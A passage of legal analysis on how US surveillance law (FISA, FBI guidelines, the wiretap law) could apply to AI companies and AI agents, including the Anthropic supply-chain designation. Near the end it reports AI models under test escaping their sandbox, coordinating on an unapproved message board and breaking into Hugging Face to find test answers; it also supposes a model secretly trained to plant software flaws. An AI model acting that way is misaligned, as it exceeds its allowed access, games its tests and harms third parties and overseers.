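The most common and least sinister link is contact with foreign governments. AI companies talk to them all the time, and American agencies can lawfully target them without suspecting any wrongdoing. Officials from the Saudi communications ministry visited OpenAI's offices on September 9, according to prosecutors' filings described in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that draws on the Financial Times. The ministry is part of a foreign government and therefore a foreign power. If the NSA were monitoring the ministry's email, it would also collect any emails OpenAI's staff sent the ministry about the visit. OpenAI would not be the target, and the emails would not make it an agent of Saudi Arabia.

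FISA's wording even seems to allow the FBI to bug an American company's conference room during such a visit. The target would be the ministry, and a room where its officials are about to meet appears to be a place that a foreign power is about to use. This is a literal reading, and a judge would probably require agents to stop recording once the visitors left. Still, it shows that the law can let the government listen inside a company it could not target.

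### Terrorist designations

The government could also create a foreign link by declaring that one exists. In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups as foreign terrorist organizations, associating them with "antifa", a loose left-wing movement. Officials also reportedly added antifa to the list of priorities for American intelligence collection. Just Security's *Bogus “Antifa” Designations and FBI Warrantless Access to Americans’ Communications* argues that these steps give the FBI a route from foreign groups to American protesters. Thomas Brzozowski, a former Justice Department lawyer who worked on domestic terrorism, warned before the designations that they would make FISA surveillance possible.

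The argument is weakest where the FBI needs a FISA order. FISA's definition of international terrorism does not mention designations, so a judge would still have to find probable cause that the group was engaged in terrorism or preparing for it. The government would then have to show that a particular American was knowingly acting for the group or helping it.

A designation could matter more for surveillance that doesn't require a judge's approval at each step. The NSA can target members of a foreign group overseas and collect their messages to Americans. The FBI can then search the Section 702 database for an American's name if it claims that the search is likely to return foreign intelligence. Just Security is most concerned about these searches. It acknowledges that the stricter rules Congress passed in 2024 seem to be working, but argues that the FBI should have to get a judge's approval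 before reading the results. One federal district court has held that the Constitution already requires this, while FISA court judges have held that it does not.

The government could not designate the Delaware AI company in the same way, because the State Department can designate only foreign organizations. It could designate a foreign hacking group that used the company's model, if the group met the legal test for terrorism. The company would not automatically become the group's agent, because FISA requires knowing help and a company with millions of users does not know who most of them are.

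The company's position would change if officials told its managers which accounts belonged to the group and the managers kept serving them. The managers could then be committing the crime of materially supporting a terrorist organization. The FBI could ask for an ordinary criminal wiretap, and might also be able to get a FISA order. In 2002 a federal judge in Chicago upheld a FISA search of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the government suspected of supporting terrorists. The charity's US incorporation did not protect it. But most AI companies would close the accounts, and the government would lose its argument.

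The searches are a more realistic risk. If an AI company's staff had exchanged emails with foreign targets, the FBI could search the database for the company's name on the theory that the results would reveal something about those targets. A new designation or intelligence priority would make such a search easier to justify in writing. Ordinary business emails still would not be foreign intelligence, but an FBI agent or supervisor would usually decide whether they were, without a judge's review.

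### How much of the company each link exposes

The links differ in how much surveillance of the company they allow. The entries below are a reading of the statute's text, since no court has addressed these situations for an AI developer.

| Link | Target | What the government may do | What it may not do on that basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee secretly works for a foreign state | The employee | Monitor the accounts and places that the employee uses, including a work account | Target the company or monitor its managers' accounts |
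| A foreign government directs and controls the company | The company | Monitor the company's accounts and offices | Monitor the private accounts of staff, unless the company also uses them |
| Staff talk to a foreign official | The official or the official's government | Collect the staff's side of those conversations | Follow the staff's other conversations |
| The company's messages are already in the Section 702 database | The foreigner whose messages the NSA collected | Search for the company's messages if this is likely to return foreign intelligence | Collect new messages from the company |

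An order against a single employee could still reveal a lot. A senior engineer's work account might contain test results, plans for new models and arguments with the chief executive about whether a system was safe to release. The FBI would see whatever colleagues sent him. If it also got permission to bug his office, it would hear everyone who spoke there. Section 702 forbade the NSA to use a foreign target as a pretext for watching someone in the United States, but FISA's rules for individual orders do not appear to contain a similar ban. So if the FBI had a solid case against one engineer, it might choose him partly to learn about his employer. A senior official would still have to certify that obtaining foreign intelligence was a significant purpose of the surveillance.

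The minimization procedures limit what the FBI can keep, though not very strictly. Ellis noted that courts give investigators some latitude because a remark that seems innocent one day may prove important later. In the Rosen case, he excused the failures to follow the procedures because they were inadvertent and the government had reported them to the FISA court and quickly corrected them. An AI company would find it hard to object because it would normally never learn that the FBI had read its engineer's mail.

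The procedures also let the FBI keep evidence of a crime and pass it to prosecutors, even if the crime has nothing to do with foreign intelligence. If the engineer's emails showed that his managers had lied to federal investigators about a dangerous model, prosecutors could use the emails to seek a search warrant for the company's records. Emails that showed only that the model could black out a region would not be evidence of a crime. To keep them, the FBI would probably have to argue that they helped it understand what the foreign intelligence service was trying to steal.

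## Broader definitions of a national security threat outside FISA

Without a FISA order, FBI agents can interview an American company's staff and recruit informants among them, and intelligence agencies can buy data about the company. None of these methods requires a judge to find that the company works for a foreign power. The executive branch sets most of the rules for using them, and it has defined threats to the country more broadly than Congress did in FISA.

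### The Attorney General's definition

The FBI's work inside the country follows the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, which Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008. Under these guidelines, agents can investigate federal crimes, collect foreign intelligence and investigate any "threat to the national security". Four kinds of matter count as such a threat:

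- international terrorism
- spying, other intelligence activities, sabotage and assassination "by, for, or on behalf of foreign powers, organizations, or persons"
- foreign computer intrusion, which means hacking or probing American computers for a foreign power
- "other matters determined by the Attorney General, consistent with Executive Order 12333" or an order that replaces it

The guidelines are broader than FISA in at least two ways. They cover sabotage for any foreign person, while FISA requires a foreign power, so only the guidelines would cover the Delaware company's managers if they sabotaged a naval base for a Canadian billionaire. The guidelines also count a company as a foreign power if a foreign government either directs or controls it, while FISA requires both. If a foreign state fund appointed most of a company's directors but gave them no instructions, that might therefore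 justify an investigation, even if it would not justify a FISA order.

The last item on the list does not mention anything foreign. An Attorney General might determine that hidden AI systems capable of causing mass blackouts fall under it. Agents could then investigate the Delaware company, whose managers are hiding such a system, even if they suspected no crime or foreign connection. No Attorney General is known to have made such a determination, so the text is the only guide to whether one would be proper.

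The text mostly suggests that it would not be. The other three items concern foreign or international threats, and lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind. Elsewhere, the guidelines list domestic terrorism separately from threats to the national security. If the term excludes domestic terrorism, it would be odd for it to include an American company's product.

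Executive Order 12333 is also mainly about foreign matters. Its stated goals include protecting the country from "foreign security threats", and it assigns the FBI to collect foreign intelligence and counter foreign spies. But it also puts special emphasis on threats from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, without limiting either to foreign sources. A government lawyer could use that passage to defend a determination about models that help people make biological weapons, but would find it much harder to defend one about blackouts.

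Even so, the company would have trouble challenging a weak determination. The guidelines are internal instructions that nobody outside the government can enforce in court. They do not require the Attorney General to publish a determination, and a classified directive sets out some of the circumstances in which agents can open an investigation. Attorneys General can also add rules by memo, as William Barr did in 2020 when he required his written approval before the FBI investigated a presidential candidate. The 2008 text may therefore be an incomplete guide to what the FBI now treats as a threat.

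### What each level of investigation allows

FBI agents could probably start looking into the Delaware company as a potential victim, without relying on the last item. The guidelines let them gather information about suspects and possible victims of crime and espionage, and many foreign intelligence services would like to steal a model that can take down power grids.

The guidelines set out three levels of investigation.

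| | Assessment | Preliminary investigation | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents need to begin | A proper purpose, such as preventing espionage, but no particular facts | Any information or allegation that points to a possible crime or threat | Facts that reasonably indicate a possible crime or threat, or a chance to obtain foreign intelligence that officials have requested |
| Supervisor's approval | Only where FBI policy requires it | Always | Always |
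| Time limit | None in the guidelines | Six months, with extensions | None |
| Methods | Public information, government records, interviews, informants, watching people in public, grand jury subpoenas for the names behind phone and email accounts | All lawful methods except wiretaps, physical searches that need a court's approval, and Section 702 collection | All lawful methods |

Although an assessment requires no suspicion, agents could use one to watch the company's offices from the street, ask its engineers for interviews and recruit one of them as an informant. If a worried engineer told them about the hidden model, they might have enough to open a preliminary investigation.

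The engineer could then secretly record meetings for the FBI, because federal wiretap law allows a recording if one participant consents. He could also hand over documents, but if agents told him to copy files he had no right to open, a court would probably treat the copying as a government search that needed a warrant.

Congress set conditions on many of the stronger tools, and the Attorney General cannot waive them. A wiretap requires a criminal wiretap order or a FISA order. The FBI can use national security letters to demand phone, internet and financial records without a judge's approval, but only in investigations of international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. FISA orders that let the FBI log whom an American contacts have the same condition, and grand jury subpoenas are for investigating possible crimes. Calling a domestic AI danger a threat to national security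 would not by itself give agents any of these tools. Without a suspected crime or a foreign link, agents would depend on public information and on people willing to talk.

The guidelines also contain some protections for Americans. They prohibit investigations whose sole purpose is to monitor protected speech, and they require agents to use the least intrusive feasible method. But agents should not hesitate to use intrusive lawful methods when a threat is serious enough. The FBI must notify the Justice Department's National Security Division within 30 days of opening a full investigation of a US person over a national security threat.

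Under a separate rule, the FBI can give the White House information about Americans' efforts to influence politics only if the Attorney General first decides that the White House needs it for a purpose such as protecting national security. This would matter to an AI company campaigning against the President's policies. The safeguard is modest because the President chooses the Attorney General and can dismiss him.

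### The CIA, the NSA and the military

Other intelligence agencies have less freedom than the FBI inside the United States. The National Security Act gives the CIA no subpoena power and no role in internal security. Agencies can collect information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, as Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy*, an article about intelligence rules and AI.

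Executive Order 12333 allows those procedures to cover, among other things, public information, information that a person or company agrees to provide, and foreign intelligence, including foreign intelligence about corporations. Agencies other than the FBI can seek significant foreign intelligence inside the country, but not to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The CIA could therefore ask the Delaware company's engineers what they had heard about a Chinese rival's model, but it could not secretly investigate the company's own model. A CIA officer would need permission under separate procedures to take a job at the company without revealing that he worked for the CIA.

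The Defense Department's 2016 manual for its intelligence agencies, which include the NSA, has a similar list and requires that information about Americans be necessary for an authorized intelligence mission. When these agencies want foreign intelligence about an American inside the country, they should use public sources or people who know they are talking to the Defense Department. Secret methods are a last resort and require a senior official's approval and coordination with the FBI.

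The government can learn more about a company with its consent than it would through a secret investigation. An AI company that wants classified work must allow inspections and report its foreign ownership. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency cleared it for top secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

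An agency can also buy access to a company's model and test it. Under guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, an agency that buys a commercial model is not treated as having collected all the personal data used to train it. An agency that tested the Delaware company's model this way might learn how dangerous it was without surveilling anyone.

In both the FBI guidelines and the Defense Department manual, "public information" includes anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. In a letter that Senator Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought records of internet connections within the United States, though not the contents of messages. Similar records for the Delaware company's servers might show when it moved a very large file and where the file went. The Supreme Court has not decided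 whether the government needs a warrant to buy data like this.

Much also depends on what an agency counts as "collected". Feldman notes that agencies generally treat information as collected once one of their offices receives it, but not if someone only views it without saving or using it. An analyst could regularly read the Delaware company's website without collecting anything, as long as he didn't save or use any of it.

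An American company secretly controlled by a foreign government is a US person under FISA but not under Executive Order 12333, which excludes any corporation that a foreign government directs and controls, openly or not. The NSA would still need a FISA order to wiretap such a company inside the country, but the executive order's limits on collecting information about Americans would not protect it.

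### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy by choosing him to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

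The White House released few details, and most of what is known about the group's charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a review of how the government learns about AI-related hacks and breaches. The group must then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the review includes jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes examining whether AI developers should be legally required to report such incidents.

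The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. Its report is supposed to cover civil liberties and the risks of overregulation as well as the dangers of AI. Trump can extend the group's work or move it to a government agency.

Leading the Force does not give Clayton power to collect information about AI companies. A White House charter cannot change FISA. Under the National Security Act, the Director of National Intelligence cannot direct or carry out FISA surveillance or searches unless a statute or executive order authorizes him to, and press accounts of the charter mention no such authority. Even if Trump signed an order giving him that role, a FISA judge would have to make the usual findings about each target.

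Clayton can influence what other agencies look for, as he could before the Force existed. The FBI guidelines let agents open a full investigation to obtain foreign intelligence that his office has requested. If he made foreign attempts to steal American AI models a priority, agents could open an investigation on that basis alone. They would have to seek information about foreign governments, organizations or people. When no crime or security threat is involved, they must also deal with Americans openly as far as practicable.

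So far Clayton has talked about getting companies to report problems rather than spying on them. In an interview on October 17, he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to make AI developers address any harm they cause. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems.

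Clayton also seems to prefer existing law to new powers. Before his appointment to the Force, he argued that consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two weeks after the appointment, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

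Early critics worried that the Force would be too weak. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Neither complaint was about surveillance.

AI companies still have a reason to care that an intelligence chief runs the group. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a bigger role in evaluating advanced models. If companies voluntarily send incident reports to the government, intelligence agencies may be able to receive them with the companies' consent. The agencies could then learn about a company's failures without targeting it, although they would need to follow their own rules on keeping the information.

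### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts have recently considered whether an American AI developer can fall under a security definition that Congress wrote with hostile suppliers in mind. The cases concern government purchasing, but they give some idea of how judges might read a broad definition of a threat.

The dispute began over a contract for Claude, which American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

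On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

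National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statutes define the risk differently. A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, take data from it, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" it.

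On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its challenge under the defense procurement law, finding that the company did not meet the law's definition. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could use a back door to tamper with Claude after the Pentagon installed the model, but it later dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

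Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before calling Anthropic a risk, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company afterwards. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act on September 25 by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He read the act as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon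 had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant it for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

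The wording explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. An American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", especially when nobody has to prove a bad motive. FISA's definitions are closer to those in the defense procurement law, because they specify who the target must be or work for. The last item in the Attorney General's definition is closer to the 2018 act. Katsas's reasoning would therefore be more useful to an official defending an FBI investigation of an AI developer than to one applying for a FISA order. This comparison is an inference, since neither court considered surveillance of Anthropic.

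A broad reading could reach other developers too. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify treating a model as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so whether a developer is treated as a risk might depend on how well it gets along with officials. CCIA, a trade association, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for expanding what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

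Supporters of the designation say the Pentagon needs to know that its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the company a security threat. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank also cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. The government may use developers' published warnings about their models against them.

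The designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors can buy and use. It does not authorize surveillance of Anthropic, such as reading its email or searching its offices. It is also poor evidence for a FISA application, because refusing a contract term does not suggest that a company works for a foreign power. An FBI agent could cite the designation when opening an assessment, but an assessment requires so little justification that the designation would make little difference.

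The designation under the 2018 act was still in force in November, although Lin's ruling had blocked the other one. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 and that the government opposed the request on November 18. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If the court rehears the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders whether the act covers a company like Anthropic.

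## Whether an AI agent can itself be a target

In FISA's phrase "agent of a foreign power", "agent" means someone who works for another party, and only a "person" can be one. FISA, which is codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, defines a person as any individual or "any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". An AI agent is not an individual, an association or a corporation. If it is a person at all, it is probably an "entity", which FISA does not define.

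### Whether software is an "entity"

Judges usually assume that each word in a list adds something. "Group", "association" and "corporation" already cover most organizations, so "entity" may reach further. The U.S. Statutes at Large show that the word was already there in 1978. The wiretap law, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, gives this reading some support. It leaves "entity" out of its definition of a person but defines a "user" of a communication service as "any person or entity", so Congress apparently thought an entity could be something other than a person in the ordinary legal sense.

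The law could treat software as a person under FISA without treating it as a person for other purposes. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a similarly limited status for advanced AI agents. As "legal actors", they would have actions attributed to them and duties imposed on them by law, without being granted rights. The paper argues for this because AI agents, unlike ordinary tools, can work out what the law requires and change their behavior. It argues that if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

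But O'Keefe and his co-authors want to change the law, and they admit that the change would be significant, so their proposal is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1978. It also concerns the duties of AI agents, not who may be surveilled.

The other words in FISA's list, however, suggest that "entity" does not cover an AI agent. Groups, associations, corporations and foreign powers all consist of people, and judges often interpret a vague word by the words around it. Elsewhere FISA refers to an entity "not substantially composed of United States persons", which suggests that an entity has members.

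Courts and legislatures have so far also classified AI systems as objects wherever they have addressed the question, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). When a car or a dog does harm, courts look for a responsible person. American courts have heard cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but those cases decide who owns the property and do not hold it responsible. Alexander, Simon and Pinard expect this approach to become harder to sustain as AI systems act more independently.

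The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on acting for others, takes the same approach. It describes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, incapable of being a principal or an agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present" and seems to have been written with simple programs in mind. He argues that the law should recognize systems that can handle situations nobody planned for. His argument is about agency law, so a judge who accepted it would still have to decide what Congress meant in FISA.

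The broad reading would also make the spreadsheet program on a foreign ministry's laptop a foreign power, which Congress can hardly have wanted. This follows because an "entity" that a foreign government directs and controls is itself a foreign power, and the broad reading treats software as an entity. A government lawyer could try to limit the reading to systems that plan their own actions, but the text contains no such limit.

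Counting an AI agent as a person would also produce an odd result about nationality. Software fits none of the categories of US person, so the agent would legally be a foreigner, even if Americans had built it in California. FISA's looser definitions for foreigners would apply to it, and an order against it could last a year instead of 90 days. The government could then watch part of an American company by naming the company's software as the target. For these reasons, the better reading is that software is not an entity, although no court is known to have decided the question.

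If the government argued otherwise, the FISA court would probably hear from an outside adviser as well. The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, as later amended, requires the court to appoint one when an application presents a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate.

### Whether software can act "knowingly"

Whether a machine can have mental states matters less under FISA than one might expect. The definitions of a foreign agent that apply to anyone, including Americans, use the word "knowingly." But one of the looser definitions for foreigners covers those who act for a country that spies in the United States, and it does not require the government to show what they knew. An AI agent that counted as a person would not be a US person, so the government could use that looser definition.

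Knowledge would matter more if an AI agent controlled a company. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern for "algorithmic entities", in which someone would set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and leave it with no human members. Such a company would clearly be an "entity" if it came before the FISA court. If the court also treated it as a US corporation, the government would have to show that the company had acted knowingly, and there would be no manager or employee whose knowledge could count. State legislatures could prevent such arrangements by amending their company laws.

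One answer, from O'Keefe and his co-authors, is that many of the mental states in law can be understood by what they do. On their account, an intention consists largely of a plan or disposition to bring something about, whether or not the system feels anything. On a similar account of knowledge, an AI agent would know that it was working for a foreign spy service if it had that information and acted on it, perhaps by hiding its reports from the company whose computers it ran on.

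They also suggest choosing whichever approach to AI mental states best protects society. That makes sense for rules that require AI agents to obey the law, but it suits surveillance law less well, because readily attributing knowledge to AI gives the government more power to conduct surveillance.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares an AI agent that breaks into computers to a chess program, "just a program pursuing its objectives" (quoted in Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). A chess program plays to win but contains no information about whom it is playing for. A model could likewise have learned to favor a foreign state's interests without containing any record of which state benefits.

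### The person behind the software

If an AI agent is not a person, it cannot be a foreign power's agent, and the government has to target whoever runs it. To get a FISA order, the government must show that its target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using the account or place to be monitored. The AI agent's activity can still help show both. A spy service that runs software through a rented account is using that account, just as if one of its officers had typed the commands.

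Under FISA, the government can describe a target whose identity is unknown instead of naming it. It still needs probable cause to believe that the operator is a foreign power or works for one. Probable cause can be difficult to establish, since an AI agent's behavior may reveal little about who started it.

The government would often be better off treating an AI agent as a tool than as a person. Under the surviving Section 702 certification, the NSA can target a foreign intelligence officer in Moscow without an individual court order because he is abroad. If the AI agent he runs on a server in Virginia were a separate person, it would arguably be a person inside the United States, whom the NSA cannot target under Section 702.

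### Three AI agents inside an American company

The table shows how these rules would apply to three cases, assuming software is not a person. No court has ruled on any of these cases, so the table is an interpretation of the statute.

| AI agent | Whom FISA could reach | What the government would find hardest to show |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy service operates it through an account at the company | The spy service | Who is operating it |
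| The company built it, but someone secretly trained it to serve a foreign state | The foreign state, and anyone who knowingly did the training for it | That the state is using the company's systems |
| It exceeds its instructions and serves nobody outside | Nobody | Any link to a foreign power |

The spy service's AI agent is the easiest case, because the service is itself a foreign power. If its software has also broken into the company's servers, the service is using those too, so a judge could approve surveillance there even though the company is a victim. The order would need strict rules for handling employees' messages. Most companies in that position would probably rather help the FBI than wait for an order.

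The secretly trained model is a harder case. Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to train a coding model to leave weaknesses in software for the American military. The engineer is an agent of a foreign power, and the FBI can seek an order for his accounts. If he resigns and leaves the country, only the model remains. If the model sends data to a server that the foreign service controls, the service is using that connection, but if it only writes flawed code, nobody abroad is in contact with it.

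A government lawyer might compare the model to a hidden microphone and argue that the foreign service is using the company's computers for as long as the model runs on them. The comparison is convincing if the service can still send the model instructions or collect its output, but less so if the service has lost contact with it, because FISA's test is whether a foreign power is using the place or is about to.

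In other versions of the case, the answer depends on what people knew. If the managers had ordered the training for the foreign service, the company itself could be a target. If the engineer had acted out of private sympathy and never contacted the foreign state, it would be doubtful that he acted "for or on behalf of" anyone.

This is also where treating software as a person would matter most. The government could then name the model as its target and describe every server running it as a place the target was using. For a popular model, that could include most of a developer's data centers and the conversations of millions of customers. A judge would have good reason to insist on a human or organizational target instead.

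The agent that exceeds its instructions has no connection to a foreign power. If the company that runs it has none either, FISA does not reach the company. Even if software were a person, the AI agent would qualify as an "agent of a foreign power" only in unusual cases. One is the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, where a foreigner can qualify without a foreign sponsor. On a literal reading, an AI agent that arranged the sale of nerve gas abroad on its own initiative could then qualify too.

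AI agents that break into a computer to do better on a test are not engaged in international terrorism, because they endanger no lives and coerce nobody. The rule that a "group" engaged in international terrorism needs no nationality therefore doesn't cover them, even though several hundred agents working together might seem to be a group.

### Consent and warrants

Investigators have other ways to watch an AI agent, some of which require no foreign link. The simplest is to ask the company that runs it. Both FISA and the wiretap law allow the government to intercept a message if one of the parties consents. If AI agents are tools, the company is the party to everything its agents send and receive, so its consent should be enough even for messages between two of its agents. The company can also hand over the logs of its own tests.

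The company needs to give permission because the wiretap law covers messages that no human wrote. It defines an electronic communication as nearly any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence". The FBI therefore could not defend secretly recording the traffic between an American company's AI agents by arguing that no person was communicating.

Consent is more complicated when a customer runs an agent on the company's service. The customer is a party to the messages, and the company mostly carries or stores them. Federal law limits when a provider can voluntarily give its customers' messages to the government, so investigators would usually need a search warrant or the customer's permission.

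Investigators can also use a warrant when a company refuses to cooperate, even if the company is not a suspect. An AI agent's logs can be unusually good evidence, because they may record its instructions, its intermediate reasoning and each action it took. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, and it is uncertain whether anyone has when an AI agent does something that no human asked it to do.

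### The computer trespasser exception

The victim of a break-in can also invite the FBI to watch the intruder. Congress allowed this in the Patriot Act of 2001. Before then it was often unclear whether the owner of a hacked computer was a party to the hacker's messages, and so whether the owner's consent was enough. Under the exception, the government can intercept the messages of a "computer trespasser" to, through or from the computer, without a judge's approval, if four conditions hold:

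- The owner or operator of the computer authorizes the interception.
- The investigators are lawfully engaged in an investigation.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the trespasser's messages will be relevant to it.
- They intercept only messages sent to or from the trespasser.

The investigators do not have to show a foreign link or identify the intruder. They normally do not need a FISA order either, because Congress also wrote the trespasser exception into FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, though in only one of its four parts. Another part covers the deliberate targeting of a known American inside the country, but only where that person can reasonably expect privacy, and under the wiretap law a trespasser cannot.

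Whether an AI agent can be a trespasser also depends on whether it is a "person", because the wiretap law defines a trespasser as "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization". (Practically any computer connected to the internet is protected.) The argument that software is a person is weaker here than under FISA, because the wiretap law's definition lists individuals, partnerships, associations, trusts and corporations but not entities.

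That probably does not defeat the exception. Hackers nearly always work through software, and they are still considered trespassers. If a company's AI agent breaks into a computer, the natural reading is that the company has accessed it, and a corporation is a person. The definition also doesn't mention intent, so a company could be a trespasser by accident, even if it had committed no crime.

The company might argue that it did not "access" anything, because its staff never meant the agent to go there. A judge would probably hesitate to accept this, because the exception exists to help victims, and a victim usually cannot tell at first whether a human chose the target.

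However, a person is not a trespasser if the computer's owner knows that he has an existing contract for access to "all or part" of it. Congress thus kept the exception from applying to customers and employees who exceed their permissions.

The exception also covers only the computer whose owner gave permission. A victim can let the FBI watch the victim's own servers, but not the network of the company that sent the agent.

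### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. It had weakened their safeguards and placed them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out around July 9. From July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. The models were looking for answers to the test.

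Fortune (2026) reported that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the events of July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face and that the attack lasted six days rather than three.

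Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took roughly ten days to recognize that its own systems were responsible. Its staff found evidence in their logs during the weekend of July 18, and the company told Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI, though Lowenstein Sandler does not give the day.

If Hugging Face had called the FBI on July 12, while the agents were still active, investigators could have started intercepting the intruder's traffic on Hugging Face's servers at once, with the company's permission, under the trespasser exception. They would not have needed to know that the intruder was an AI system or whose it was. But they might have struggled to intercept only the intruder's messages, because agents using stolen credentials could resemble legitimate users.

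The agents also worked through other companies' services, where they gained access to four accounts. Hugging Face could not have authorized interception on those services, so the FBI would have needed permission from each owner or operator. One of the agents' staging points was a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. It is debatable whether using an open service counts as access "without authorization".

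The FBI could also have sought a criminal wiretap. On July 12 the facts looked like ordinary hacking, and a judge could reasonably have inferred that an unknown individual was committing a felony.

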